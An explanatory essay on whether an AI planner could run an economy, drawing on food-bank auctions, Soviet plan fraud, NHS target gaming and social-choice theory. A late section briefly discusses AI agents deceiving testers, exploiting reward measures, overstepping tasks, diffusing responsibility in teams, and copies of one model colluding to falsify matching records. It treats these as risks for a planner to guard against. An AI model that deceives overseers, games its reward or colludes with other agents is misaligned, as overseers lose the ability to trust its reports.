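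The auctions revealed preferences that nobody at headquarters had guessed. A pound of cereal sold for as many shares as 49 pounds of fresh produce, which most food banks already had in plenty. In the published version of *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, Prendergast (2022) estimated that the new allocation made the food worth 21 percent more, a gain of $115 million a year. Food donations also rose by over 100 million pounds, though the auctions may not have caused the whole increase. The auctions were still running twice a day in late 2025, according to Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025).

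Altmann's *Choice by Design* uses bids from 2014 to 2017 to simulate what would have happened under the old system. The auctions raised the value of a day's food from the equivalent of 215 tons to 320. About 16 percent of the gain came from offering each load to every food bank instead of only the first ten or so in the queue. Another 36 percent came from letting food banks show how much they wanted a load. The remaining 48 percent came from offering many loads at once, so that a food bank could choose among them. A central office could have made some of these improvements without a currency.

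Altmann's estimates also suggest that a modern planner could learn much of what the bids reveal. Changes in food banks' stocks explain about 93 percent of the variation in bidding that the rest of the model doesn't explain, and a computer can track stocks. But if the planner sent more food to food banks with low stocks, managers would have a reason to under-record what they had. In the auction, a food bank that exaggerates its need has to spend more shares and has fewer left for the next load.

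This system creates useful prices without allocating food by private wealth. But it does not refute Mises, because the food already exists, so nobody has to choose how to produce it.

### Inside Walmart

Phillips and Rozworski's main example of planning inside a firm is Walmart. Tills record what each store sells, and the company's computers use those records to calculate what to send from its warehouses and what to order from suppliers. Stores don't bid against each other for stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think Walmart's headquarters can now learn more from sales data about what customers like than a local shopkeeper knows. They also note that coordinating through a centre takes fewer links. If 100 stores coordinated directly with one another, they would need 9,900 links, counting each direction separately, whereas a headquarters needs only 100.

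Sales records are hard to falsify because the money received has to match them. But a product that is out of stock has no sales, however popular it is, so the records don't show what customers looked for and couldn't find.

The usual objection to citing Walmart as an example of central planning is that it buys and sells at market prices, which a national planner would lack. Walmart knows what soup costs because suppliers compete to sell it, and what a driver costs because other companies hire drivers too. It also needs these prices to calculate profit, which is its goal. Walmart does rely on the market to value things, but it moves a huge variety of goods between thousands of places without using prices between its own stores, and Gosplan could not have handled that much detail.

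Phillips and Rozworski also point to the American retailer Sears, which its chairman, Eddie Lampert, split into more than thirty competing units in 2008. The units fought over advertising space and shared costs, and Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018. Sears was already losing customers before the split, so its bankruptcy is only weak evidence against markets inside firms.

### Metals in wartime

Early in the Second World War, American officials gave military contracts priority ratings, and the factory with the higher rating got its steel first. Soon so many contracts had top ratings that the ratings meant little. In November 1942 the War Production Board, the agency in charge of industry, announced the Controlled Materials Plan, which came fully into force the following July. Every quarter it went through four steps:

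1. Contractors listed the steel, copper and aluminium they needed for their tanks, ships or aircraft.
2. The army, the navy and other agencies, including one for civilian needs, added up these lists and sent the totals to the Board.
3. The Board compared the totals with the expected supply and cut them to fit.
4. The agencies divided what they got among their contractors, who passed some of it on to subcontractors.

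This was a material balance like Gosplan's, but for three metals instead of two thousand goods. Nearly every weapon needed at least one of the three, so the Board could control the size of the whole programme without planning every part.

Contractors and agencies had as much reason to pad their requests as Soviet managers did. But the army was the customer, and it could tell whether the tanks arrived and worked. The goal was also unusually clear. The government stopped the production of private cars in February 1942, and most people accepted this because they wanted to win the war and expected the restrictions to end with it. The contractors were private firms that had learned their methods in a market, and they still paid wages and bought parts at money prices, though the government controlled many of those prices.

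The plan lasted little more than two years, too short a time to show whether it could have kept up with new technology or changing tastes. It also deserves less credit for the wartime boom than it sometimes gets. American munitions output peaked near the end of 1943, only months after the plan took full effect, so most of the growth happened under the muddled system before it.

### AI agents that share a resource

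In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested whether one AI agent serves a group better than a team of agents, one for each person, that can message each other. They wrote 77 scenarios in four simulated settings: researchers sharing an overnight budget of AI computing, programmers sharing a queue for adding code before a deadline, patients calling a fully booked clinic, and groups sharing a food order or a booking. They usually ran each scenario 20 times with each arrangement. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as percentages of the best possible outcome.

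| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Code queue | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. A single agent followed the request about twice as often as a team did.

Many agents in large teams did nothing. When the number of agents sharing a computing budget rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 percent to 10 percent. Agents also acted too early. In the group orders, agents almost always sent the message with the request, but the agent that placed the order had it in view when ordering only about half to two-thirds of the time.

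Another experiment suggests that agents may also fail because they make similar choices. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity. In two models, groups completed more requests when each agent received a different random number than when all nine received the same number. Agents with identical information probably tended to crowd into the same service.

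Other changes also helped teams of agents, without putting one agent in charge of everything. Paliskara and colleagues gave some teams a leader that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. With four or eight users, these teams beat the single agent. In the code queue, teams reached 97 percent once the agents knew the release manager's order of priority and the leader had dropped the last item. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams rose from 71 to 95 percent after each agent received firmer instructions about booking. Much of the single agent's advantage seems to have come from having clear priorities and acting on them.

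The study is weaker evidence about planning and markets than its results suggest, because the agents had no currency. An agent with an urgent job could argue for computing time but could not outbid the others, so the study compared a planner with something closer to a committee than a market. The users also told their agents the truth, so the single agent never had to handle exaggerated claims.

### How far a whole society meets the conditions

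| | Who sets the goal | Where the figures come from | Who could gain by lying | Outside prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Regulators and PJM | Bids and meters | Plants with few rivals | Yes, for fuel |
| Food banks | The charity, through budgets | Bids | Few, since bids cost shares | Hardly any |
| Walmart | Its owners | Tills and stock records | Some managers and suppliers | Yes |
| Wartime metals | The government | Contractors' lists | Contractors and agencies | Yes, but controlled |
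| AI agents | The researchers | Users' requests | Users, but none did | None |

In all five cases, people had set the goal before the calculation began, and it was narrow enough for others to check the results. PJM's program minimizes the cost of meeting demand but does not assess whether the demand is worthwhile. When data centres began to need more power than the region could reliably supply, Monitoring Analytics said that connecting them to the grid was a matter for public regulators. The planner of a whole society would face such questions constantly, and there would be no separate authority to answer them unless the planner's designers created one.

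Most of the systems also make decisions quickly, and their mistakes soon become apparent. PJM can correct a bad dispatch in five minutes, and a food bank that loses an auction can bid again the same afternoon. A society also has to decide which power stations to build and what to teach its children, and it may take decades to learn whether it chose well. PJM has had the most trouble with its own longest-term decisions.

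Only the food banks and the AI agents worked largely without outside prices, and neither had to choose between different ways of producing goods. The other systems depend on the markets around them. If an AI planner took over the gas supply as well as the grid, power stations would no longer have a market price for fuel to use in their bids, and PJM would have no independent price to check those bids against. A planner that succeeded in one industry after another might therefore find each new one harder, because fewer markets would be left to supply prices.

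An AI planner could avoid some of this by copying Feeding America, giving people and firms budgets and letting them bid. That would preserve prices but leave many decisions to the bidders. The planner would still have to decide how large each budget should be. Feeding America could base budgets on a count of poor people only because its members already agreed on whom to help.

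## Would people game an AI planner as they gamed Soviet targets?

A food bank that exaggerates its need has to spend more of its shares, but a Soviet manager who exaggerated often came out ahead, because pay and promotion depended on the ratio of reported output to planned output. *Forging Success* (Harrison, 2010) cites figures from the economist Joseph Berliner, who interviewed emigrants from Soviet industry. A director whose output fell one percentage point short of the monthly plan lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 percent of basic salary, and in some cases up to 200 percent. Managers protected their bonuses by making whatever the target counted, hiding machines and materials from the planners and, if that was not enough, reporting goods that did not exist.

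### Heavy tubes and unfinished flats

The best-known story of Soviet gaming is a cartoon in the humour magazine *Krokodil*, which showed a factory that had met its nail target, set by weight, with one gigantic nail. The cartoon exaggerated a real problem. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev complained in a 1959 speech that factories made chandeliers as heavy as possible because their plans were set in tonnes. Planners also counted steel tubes by the tonne, so factories favoured thick tubes, which were easier to make. According to *Optimizing things in the USSR*, thin tubes were always in short supply.

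Harrison found worse cases in once-secret files from the Soviet courts and from the Communist Party's control commission, which investigated wrongdoing by party members. In the last days of 1960, officials in the industrial city of Chelyabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished although they lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and some had no roofs. The housing accepted as finished in 1959 needed 11 million rubles of repairs, and the city administration had shared out a million-ruble bonus for that year's plan. Plan results were measured in finished buildings, and the people who decided which buildings qualified stood to gain from the count.

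### Hidden machines and undeclared fields

Managers also had a respectable reason to deceive the planners. Supplies often failed to arrive, and a ministry could raise a target halfway through the quarter, so a careful director kept spare metal, machines and workers for emergencies. He had to hide this reserve because planners who knew of it would have put it to use.

Harrison found a textile factory near Vladimir that met its 1952 plan with machines it was not supposed to have, and a cotton farm in Uzbekistan that inflated its 1958 yield per hectare by not counting some fields. Such cases are rare in the files, probably because hiding resources worked. A factory with hidden stocks delivers its goods, so no customer complains. The few managers who were caught had also broken other rules, and an insider had reported them for corruption, nepotism or the like.

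Hoarding spreads because a factory that secretly stores steel leaves less for others, which then have more reason to hoard too. An AI planner that delivered supplies reliably would remove much of the motive to hoard, without having to catch anyone.

### Goods that did not exist

Russians called the fictional output that managers added to their reports *pripiski*. Emigrants told Western researchers that small additions were common and large ones too dangerous, but Harrison's files contain many large ones. In the 59 trials from 1946 and 1947 with surviving summaries, the fraud averaged 25 percent of the plan, and in 88 party investigations from 1943 to 1962 it averaged 22 percent. Both accounts may be right, because the authorities probably selected serious cases, and thousands of small lies may never have reached a file.

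The simplest large fraud was to report output before producing it. On 31 August 1943, a tank factory in Chelyabinsk reported that it had met its August plan, which it did not complete until 15 September. By the end of September it was 44 percent short of that month's plan but reported fulfilling 100.3 percent of it. The local party secretary knew, and told the director to catch up quietly. The minister then awarded the factory third prize in a national competition. Its workers knew they had not earned the prize and began to grumble, which probably helped expose the scheme.

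Other frauds needed the seller and the buyer to cooperate. In November 1960 the Ukrainian government was short of potatoes and let farms meet their plans with certificates promising delivery in the spring. Officials in the Ovruch district issued certificates for 2,000 tonnes, and the state buying office paid the farms 680,000 rubles. By spring the potatoes were gone, so the farms bought the certificates back at the retail price of the potatoes, for 1.4 million rubles. The farms lost 720,000 rubles, and people in eastern Ukraine went without potatoes. On paper, the farms had sold their potatoes to the buying office, which had sold them on, so an auditor who compared the seller's records with the buyer's would have found that they matched.

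### Three years' meat in one

The largest known fraud of this kind began with Khrushchev's goal of overtaking the United States in meat production. *Scandal in Riazan* (Gorlizki 2013) describes how Ryazan, a farming region southeast of Moscow, came to lead the campaign. The region had delivered 48,400 tonnes in 1958, and its party conference promised 75,000 for 1959. Three days later, one of Khrushchev's aides arrived to ask for 150,000, and the region's party leader, Aleksei Larionov, agreed.

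In October, Larionov called the district secretaries together and asked each in turn whether he would meet his share. One of them recalled that nobody asked how they would do it. Officials telephoned the districts at night to ask for more cattle. Farms slaughtered animals they needed for breeding, bought meat elsewhere and sold it to the state a second time, and counted deliveries they had not yet made. On 16 December the region announced that it had reached 150,000 tonnes. The true figure was 60,000, and the campaign left the region's collective farms almost 350 million rubles in debt. Larionov killed himself in September 1960, during the investigation.

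Gorlizki doubts that fear and enthusiasm explain the whole affair. Kirov, a similar farming region, also had a bullying leader who wanted to be first in the country for meat, but its officials falsified far less. In Ryazan the men around Larionov had worked together for about ten years and had cheated on a smaller scale before, so they trusted each other to keep quiet. Two regions are a small sample, but the comparison suggests a planner should worry about ties among officials as well as about bonuses.

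Harrison adds that the outcome would have been worse if Larionov had tried to meet the target honestly instead of lying. The farms would have killed even more of their herds, leaving less meat for years afterwards. A planner that could stop every false report, but could not detect that its own target was impossible, would have caused this greater slaughter.

### Why an honest manager held back

After Ryazan tripled its output, it was given a target of 200,000 tonnes for 1960. Soviet planners usually based next year's target on this year's result, so even honest managers had reason to produce less than they could. Alec Nove wrote that a wise director would beat the plan by 5 percent but never by 25. Managers who lied also tended to stay close to the plan. In the 16 of Harrison's cases where the files record the false figure, the lowest was 100 percent of the plan and the median was 100.9 percent.

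The ratchet effect has a simple formula, which comes from Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. Suppose a factory earns a bonus of *b* rubles for each tonne above its target. If *q*ₜ is this year's target and *y*ₜ this year's output, the planner closes a share λ of the gap between them when setting the next target:

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *q*ₜ + λ(*y*ₜ − *q*ₜ)

An extra tonne now earns *b*. It also raises next year's target by λ tonnes, the following year's by λ(1 − λ), and so on, and each increase cuts a later bonus. If the manager discounts the future at a rate of *r* a year, those losses are worth *b*λ/(λ + *r*) today. The extra tonne is therefore really worth

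*b* − *b*λ/(λ + *r*) = *b*/(1 + λ/*r*)

With a bonus of 60 rubles, λ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.1, the manager gains 60 rubles now and loses 30 next year, 15 the year after, then 7.5 and so on. Discounted to today, the losses total 50 rubles, so the bonus is worth only 10 rubles to the manager, a sixth of what the planner thinks it is offering.

Nobody in this model lies, and the planner already measures output perfectly, so better measurement would not change the result. A faster planner could make matters worse. If it closed half the gap every month instead of every year, the manager would lose the later bonuses almost at once, and an extra tonne would be worth less than one ruble.

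The planner uses last year's output as a guide because it cannot see what the factory is capable of. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) observe in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that the firm generally knows more about its production possibilities than the planner does. The planner could instead fix its targets for ten years ahead. That would set λ to zero and restore the full bonus, provided that managers believed the promise and the targets were not badly wrong.

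Capitalist firms have the same problem with their workers (Bhaskar, 2014), but those workers can often leave. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which people held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market. Competition nearly eliminated the effect, whether conditions favoured the firms or the workers. This suggests that managers would hold back under a single AI planner in charge of a whole economy, because those who disliked its targets would have no other employer to go to.

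### Ambulances that took eight minutes

None of this requires a dictatorship. From 2001 the English health department rated each National Health Service organization yearly, from zero to three stars, based on about 50 kinds of target. A few key targets counted most, and managers who missed them could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares this system with the Soviet one.

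One key target required ambulances to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In 1999–2000 some services managed only 40 percent. By 2002–03, when the target counted towards their star ratings, the worst service was close to 70 percent. Inspectors then found that a third of the services had "corrected" their times. The number of calls normally tails off gradually as response times lengthen, but the altered records had a spike at eight minutes, apparently because staff had changed the times of calls that took between eight and nine. The services also decided for themselves which calls were life-threatening, and the share they classified that way ranged from under 10 percent to over 50 percent.

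Emergency departments had to deal with patients within four hours. Some left people in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them in time. Others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring. Patients were also not supposed to wait on a trolley for more than 12 hours after being admitted, so some hospitals put the trolleys in hallways and called them beds. Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96 percent of patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients in a survey said they had. In the most harmful case, an eye clinic met its target for first appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-ups, which had no target, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

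Despite these cases, waits did fall under the targets. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) compared England with Scotland, which had the same kind of health service but did not punish managers for long waits. Relative to Scotland, the proportion of English patients on the list who had waited over six months for planned treatment fell by about 20 percent, and the proportion who had waited over a year fell by close to 60 percent. A later paper by the same team, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, looked for damage to other parts of patient care and found none. However, OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* found that across 161 English hospital organizations, shorter waits went with more patients returning after discharge, though this correlation can have other causes.

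The four-hour rule did better still. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found that the rule shortened affected patients' stays in emergency departments by 21 minutes and cut their mortality by 14 percent, though it also distorted doctors' decisions and led them to admit more people. Over the year after the visit, deaths fell proportionally less, from 9 percent of these patients to 8.7 percent. According to the IFS's *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, that still meant around 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13 alone.

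A target can therefore be worth having even if it leads to a good deal of cheating. The waiting-time target did some good partly because patients cared about waiting time, so they benefited when a hospital really shortened its waits. A factory that really made its tubes heavier to meet a target usually did harm.

Private companies show a similar pattern. Harrison cites a 2009 survey of more than 3,000 firms in over 50 countries. Among firms whose senior executives had no performance-related pay, 6.6 percent reported accounting fraud, compared with 10.5 percent where performance determined up to half of their pay and 15.5 percent where it determined more than half.

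### What an AI planner could catch

Many of these tricks relied on nobody looking closely. A scanner at the gate of the tank factory would have recorded when each tank left. Satellite positioning can show when an ambulance arrived without relying on the crew's report, and a program can search all of a country's statistics for spikes just inside a target. An AI could detect from photographs that an apartment block had no roof.

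The potato fraud is harder to detect, because the farms and the buying office gave matching reports. But Harrison points out that such schemes left traces elsewhere. The farms' finances worsened, shops seemed to be selling well, and families in the towns had unspent cash but not enough food. There was also no freight wagon that had carried the potatoes. An AI planner could compare all these records, which Soviet auditors seldom had time to do. For each record added to the comparison, the farms would have to persuade someone else to lie. Harrison argues that a fraud needs enough people to cover for it, but that each additional person might also inform on it.

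More reliable detection would allow milder punishment. Lying is profitable if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. If a false report brings a manager 3,000 rubles and the chance of detection is 5 percent, the penalty has to exceed 60,000 rubles to deter it. If the chance is 60 percent, a penalty just over 5,000 is enough. The Soviet authorities usually caught few managers and punished them lightly. Four out of five party investigations ended in a transfer or something milder. During short campaigns, however, the courts handed out long prison terms and, in 1946 and 1947, four death sentences.

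Using many measures at once also helps, but less than one might expect. The English star ratings used about 50, and managers concentrated on the few that their jobs depended on. Bevan and Hood cite an economic model by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom in which neither a few good measures nor many poor ones prevent serious distortion if important parts of the work go unmeasured. An AI planner could measure more of the work, and with access to the eye clinic's appointment records, it might have noticed the missing follow-up appointments within weeks.

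Harrison cites experiments in which close monitoring deterred cheating but also weakened people's own inclination to be honest, so that those who thought they could get away with a lie became more willing to tell it. That inclination is valuable to a planner because honest people can report their own failures without a sensor detecting them. In 2000 a London hospital, St George's, reported two runs of bad results in its own heart and lung transplants and suspended the programme before the government acted.

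### Learning what the model rewards

People who know that a program is judging them can study it. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, describes a setting in which somebody publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants, and each applicant then decides whether looking acceptable is worth the effort or money.

Suppose an AI planner gives a new machine, worth 12,000 rubles, to every factory with a maintenance score of at least 70 out of 100. A manager can spend 1,000 rubles on paperwork that raises the score by one point but does nothing for maintenance. Factories with true scores from 58 to 69 will then spend enough to reach 70. A planner that foresees this can raise the pass mark to 82, which is worth reaching only for factories with a true score of at least 70. The right factories now get the machines, but one with a true score of 75 has to spend 7,000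 rubles on useless paperwork to get a machine it already deserved.

Managers will also have AI systems, which will make paperwork cheap. If the paperwork to raise a factory's score by one point costs 500 rubles, the planner has to raise the pass mark to 94. At 300 rubles the pass mark would have to be 110, but the scale stops at 100, so a factory with a true score of 65 can reach any mark the planner sets. Better prediction won't help much with this. The planner needs measures that cost as much to fake as to earn, such as a record of how often the machines actually broke down.

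The planner could also keep its rule secret. Bevan and Hood think the openness of the English targets made the gaming worse. But managers can work out a secret rule by watching which factories get machines, especially if they use an AI to compare them. Secrecy also means that managers whose factories lose out unfairly can't challenge the rule, because they have never been shown it.

A planner that keeps learning from new data runs into a related difficulty. Its predictions change how people behave, which makes the predictions wrong. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this *Performative Prediction* in a 2020 paper and worked out when repeated retraining settles down. Take managers who pad their requests for steel, and a planner that cuts each request by the average padding it saw in the last round. Suppose managers pad by 10 tonnes when they expect no cut, and by a further ε tonnes for each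 tonne they expect the planner to cut. If *c*ₜ is the cut in round *t*, then

*c*ₜ₊₁ = 10 + ε*c*ₜ

If ε is 0.5, the cuts go from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and approach 20. The planner then gets the average right, but any manager who asks for the true amount receives 20 tonnes too little. If managers make up for every cut in full, ε is 1, and both the padding and the cuts keep growing by 10 tonnes a round. An AI assistant that predicts the planner's next cut for its manager pushes ε towards 1. Payments that reward truthful reports would prevent this escalation in cases where the planner can use them.

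### Simulated taxpayers

Researchers have let AI workers look for loopholes in an AI planner's rules. In *The AI Economist* (2022), Zheng, Trott and colleagues simulated a small world in which workers gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses for income. The planner set the income tax, trying to balance equality and output. Both the workers and the planner learned by trial and error.

Without being taught, the workers discovered a tax dodge: earning a lot in one tax period and little in the next. This lowers their total tax whenever the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tax is 40 percent on the first 10 coins and 20 percent on anything above that. A worker who earns 10 coins in each of two periods pays 8, while one who earns nothing and then 20 pays only 6. Despite such dodges, the learned taxes struck a better balance than a standard formula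 from economics.

This was an encouraging early result, because the planner had adapted to taxpayers who were adapting to it. But it could rerun its small simulated economy until it had learned how the workers would respond, while a real planner gets only one run. The workers could also time their income but could not hide it or bribe an official.

Later systems replaced the simple workers with language models. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated up to a hundred workers, with incomes and backgrounds drawn from American census statistics, and used another language model to propose tax brackets. The proposed taxes again produced higher total welfare than a standard formula did. The workers responded to taxes by changing how much they worked, so the experiment provides little evidence about evasion.

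Fernández Salguero's simulation tested lying more directly. Exaggerating left participants worse off by an average of 0.67 on the simulation's scoring scale, but the simulation tried only one pattern of exaggeration. Fernández Salguero warns that the result does not prove that honesty is always best, especially when several people lie together, as the farms and the buying office did in Ovruch.

### When the subordinates are AI systems

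Putting an AI agent in charge of each factory would remove the human managers' motives for lying, but the agents could still have learned in training to exploit the measure that decides their reward.

Tests before release have already found AI models that deceive people or overstep their assigned tasks. These tests let developers correct a model before anyone relies on it, but they are also targets. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, it may have become honest or may have learned what the testers look for.

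Agents can also fail a planner without deceiving anyone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examines why teams of AI agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Soviet law made factory directors personally responsible for everything in their plants, which gave them a reason to check for problems but also a reason to hide any they found. An AI agent in charge of checking would have less reason to hide problems if its reward did not depend on the factory's output.

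Collusion might be easier for AI agents than for people. Larionov's circle needed ten years to build enough trust to falsify a region's meat supply. If the agents running the farms, the buying office and the railway were copies of one model, each could predict fairly well what the others would do, and they might produce matching false records without discussing it. A planner could reduce the risk by using models from different developers and training the auditing agents differently from the agents they audit. It could also run a copy of an agent through a staged fraud to see whether the copy joins in.

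The planner would still lack one source of information that the Soviet authorities had, complaints from workers. Workers at the tank factory complained about a prize because they knew they had not earned it. If AI agents did all the factory's work, somebody would have to train them to complain when a false report made their own factory look good.

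## Can a society's goal be written down for an optimizer?

Even if every manager and AI agent told the truth, a planner would still need a score for ranking plans. In the earlier example of pumps and boilers, changing the score changed the plan and the shadow prices. Kantorovich did not have to invent a score for the Plywood Trust, because the trust had told him what mix of wood it needed.

### The given assortment

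Kantorovich called such a mix a "given assortment" and used the same device for national planning. Planners fix the proportions in which they want goods, and the program makes as much as it can in those proportions. If one set contains *a*₁ units of the first good, *a*₂ of the second and so on, and the economy makes *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the score is the number of complete sets:

min(*x*₁/*a*₁, *x*₂/*a*₂, …, *x*ₙ/*a*ₙ)

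Suppose the planners want three nappies for every towel. A plan for 3,000 nappies and 1,000 towels scores 1,000. A plan for 30,000 nappies and 999 towels scores 999, so the program ranks it lower. That ranking makes sense for a trust filling an order, but most parents would choose the second plan.

Gardner remarks that some idea of value presumably lay behind the trust's mix, but that this was not the engineers' concern. A national planner has no outside customer to supply the mix. Shalizi points out in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* that taking the mix as given only defers the problem of valuing the goods, because whoever sets the proportions also sets the relative values. In Gardner's example with two peeling machines, a plan for equal amounts of birch and pine makes birch worth twice as much as pine. If the plan were for nine units of pine to one of birch, the two woods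 would be worth the same. Alec Nove called the values planners impose this way "planners' preferences".

### The Soviet search for a criterion

In the 1960s Soviet economists tried to state the national goal openly. Many of them worked at the Central Economic-Mathematical Institute, which the Academy of Sciences set up in Moscow in 1963. Their programme, the System for Optimal Functioning of the Economy (SOFE), was meant to supply the models for Glushkov's computer network. *The Growth and Marcescence of SOFE* (Ericson, 2018) lists three proposals for what the models should maximize. Katsenelinboigen, an economist who took part in the work, describes a fourth, by Viktor Novozhilov, in *Mathematical Economics in the Soviet Union* (1986).

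| Proposal | What the plan would do | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Kantorovich | Make the most of a mix set by political leaders | Which mix |
| Novozhilov | Use the least labour to make a fixed list of final goods | Which goods, and how to compare a surgeon's hour with a porter's |
| Nemchinov | Meet "rational, scientifically based norms" | What people should have beyond basic needs |
| Volkonskii | Follow users' demand | How much each user's demand should count |

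Novozhilov's version looked the most Marxist because it measured everything in labour. Katsenelinboigen thought this had a serious drawback, since it took the quantities of final goods as given and so left out the most important choice, how much of each good to produce. Other economists preferred to maximize people's satisfaction. They also worked out how to pass such a goal down the hierarchy, with each level setting the prices at which the level below maximizes profit. This was an advance, but it assumed that somebody at the top could measure satisfaction.

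Gosplan adopted none of these criteria. According to Ericson, it regarded the optimal plans as forecasts at best, because they lacked the force of orders. For the 1976–1990 long-term plan, Gosplan built a model with 18 sectors and a more detailed table of 260 products, but never used the results in an actual plan.

The missing criterion was only one of the reasons. The models also depended on more than 400 million norms, many of them deliberately optimistic to put pressure on factories, and administrators feared that indirect controls would weaken their hold on the economy. Katsenelinboigen adds that political leaders had liked mathematical planning because it seemed to promise efficiency without sharing power. A published criterion would have threatened their power, since anyone could have used it to check their decisions. Sutela, in *Talous ja politiikka sosialismissa*, distinguishes proposals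 to guide the economy by fixed criteria from proposals to make it a field of independent activity. Both would have left politicians with less to decide. The episode therefore doesn't rule out a workable criterion, but every proposal on the list needed a judgment that the mathematics could not supply.

### Twelve billion weights

Shalizi's argument that this judgment is out of reach has four steps:

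1. The score needs a weight for every good, and goods in different places need separate weights.
2. Nobody has preferences that detailed, so a planner or a dictator would have to make most of them up.
3. Citizens disagree, and they can only debate and vote on summaries of the plan. The planning office then fills in the details, which depend on values as much as the summary does.
4. Even if everyone agrees on a plan and the planners carry it out perfectly, people may dislike the result, because they were guessing about what they wanted.

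Giving each of Nove's 12 million products a separate weight in each of a thousand places would require 12 billion weights. A person setting one every second, without sleeping, would need about 380 years.

AI weakens the second step considerably. A system could ask people to make a few hundred comparisons and predict the rest, as it might guess someone's views on trams from their views on buses. AI also helps with the third step. If citizens vote for better health care, somebody has to choose between one city hospital and twenty village clinics. An AI planner could show voters what each choice would mean for their own street, and each voter could have an AI assistant read the full plan. But the system would still make many value judgments that no voter saw, and better prediction doesn't settle what to do when voters disagree. Shalizi claims only that nobody has shown how to solve the problem,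 and admits he has no proof that it is insoluble.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Suppose three equal groups of voters rate three plans from 0 to 10.

| | Homes | Hospitals | Railways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Group 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **16** | **19** | **12** |

If people vote on two plans at a time, homes beat hospitals, hospitals beat railways, and railways beat homes, each by two groups to one. An optimizer can't use this result, because no set of scores can rank every plan above the one it beats.

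The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem is not limited to majority voting. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. If everybody prefers one option to another, the rule must rank that option higher, and its ranking of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. The only rule that meets these conditions is to copy one particular person's ranking and ignore everybody else's. More computing power cannot get around this, because the theorem is about which rules exist.

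The public interest can still have meaning under Arrow's theorem. If voters' disagreements all lie along one line, such as how high taxes should be, majority voting gives a consistent ranking. The theorem also applies only to rules that ignore how strongly people feel. Adding up the ratings in the table puts hospitals first without any circle, but it treats a 10 from one group as equal to a 10 from another, which is a judgment about whose feelings count. Groups can also gain by exaggerating. If Group 3 raised its rating for homes from 6 to 10, homes would win by 20 to 19, and Group 3 would avoid the plan it likes least. An AI planner can therefore have a reasonable goal, but it can't derive one from people's rankings alone without giving up a condition that most people would find fair.

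### The goal in a market

It would be unfair to hold this against planning alone, because markets also weigh some people's wants more heavily than others'. Suppose Anna has 90 dollars, Boris has 10, and both spend all of it on bread. If there are 100 loaves, the price settles at a dollar, so Anna gets 90 loaves and Boris gets 10. If each person's benefit grows with the logarithm of the bread they eat, a planner would reach the same division by choosing *a* loaves for Anna and *b* for Boris to

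maximize 90 log *a* + 10 log *b*, subject to *a* + *b* = 100

With equal weights, the planner would give them 50 loaves each. The economist Takashi Negishi proved in 1960 that a competitive market always maximizes some weighted sum of this kind, with larger weights for people to whom an extra dollar matters less, usually the rich. Shalizi argues that using these weights is as much a choice of values as giving planners an objective function, and points out that at the extreme it starves people.

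Still, nobody has to write the weights down in a market, and a government can change them by taxing Anna and giving the money to Boris. Feeding America did something similar when it gave food banks shares in proportion to need. A market can therefore serve a fairer goal without anyone listing the value of each kind of food, though somebody still has to decide how much each person can spend.

### Why more optimization can do more harm

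A planner that gets most of the weights in its goal right can still produce a bad plan, depending on how hard it optimizes. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government relies on them for control. Economists and computer scientists have since given several precise versions of this observation, now called Goodhart's law.

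In the mildest version, the measure equals the true value plus a random error. If both follow bell curves, a project that measures *m* points above average has an expected true value of

*m* × σ²ᵥ/(σ²ᵥ + σ²ₑ)

points above average, where σ²ᵥ is the variance of the true values and σ²ₑ that of the errors. If the two variances are equal, a project that looks 100 points better than average is really about 50 points better. Planners who select harder will be more disappointed, but they still get better projects.

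The result is worse when the score leaves something out. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed this case in the 2020 paper *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Suppose a town has 33,000 hours of work a week to divide between housing, food and care for the old. With each amount measured in thousands of hours, the town's true welfare is the sum of the three square roots, but the planner's score includes only housing and food.

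| Housing | Food | Care | Planner's score | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 25 | 4.0 | 9.0 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 6.6 | 9.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
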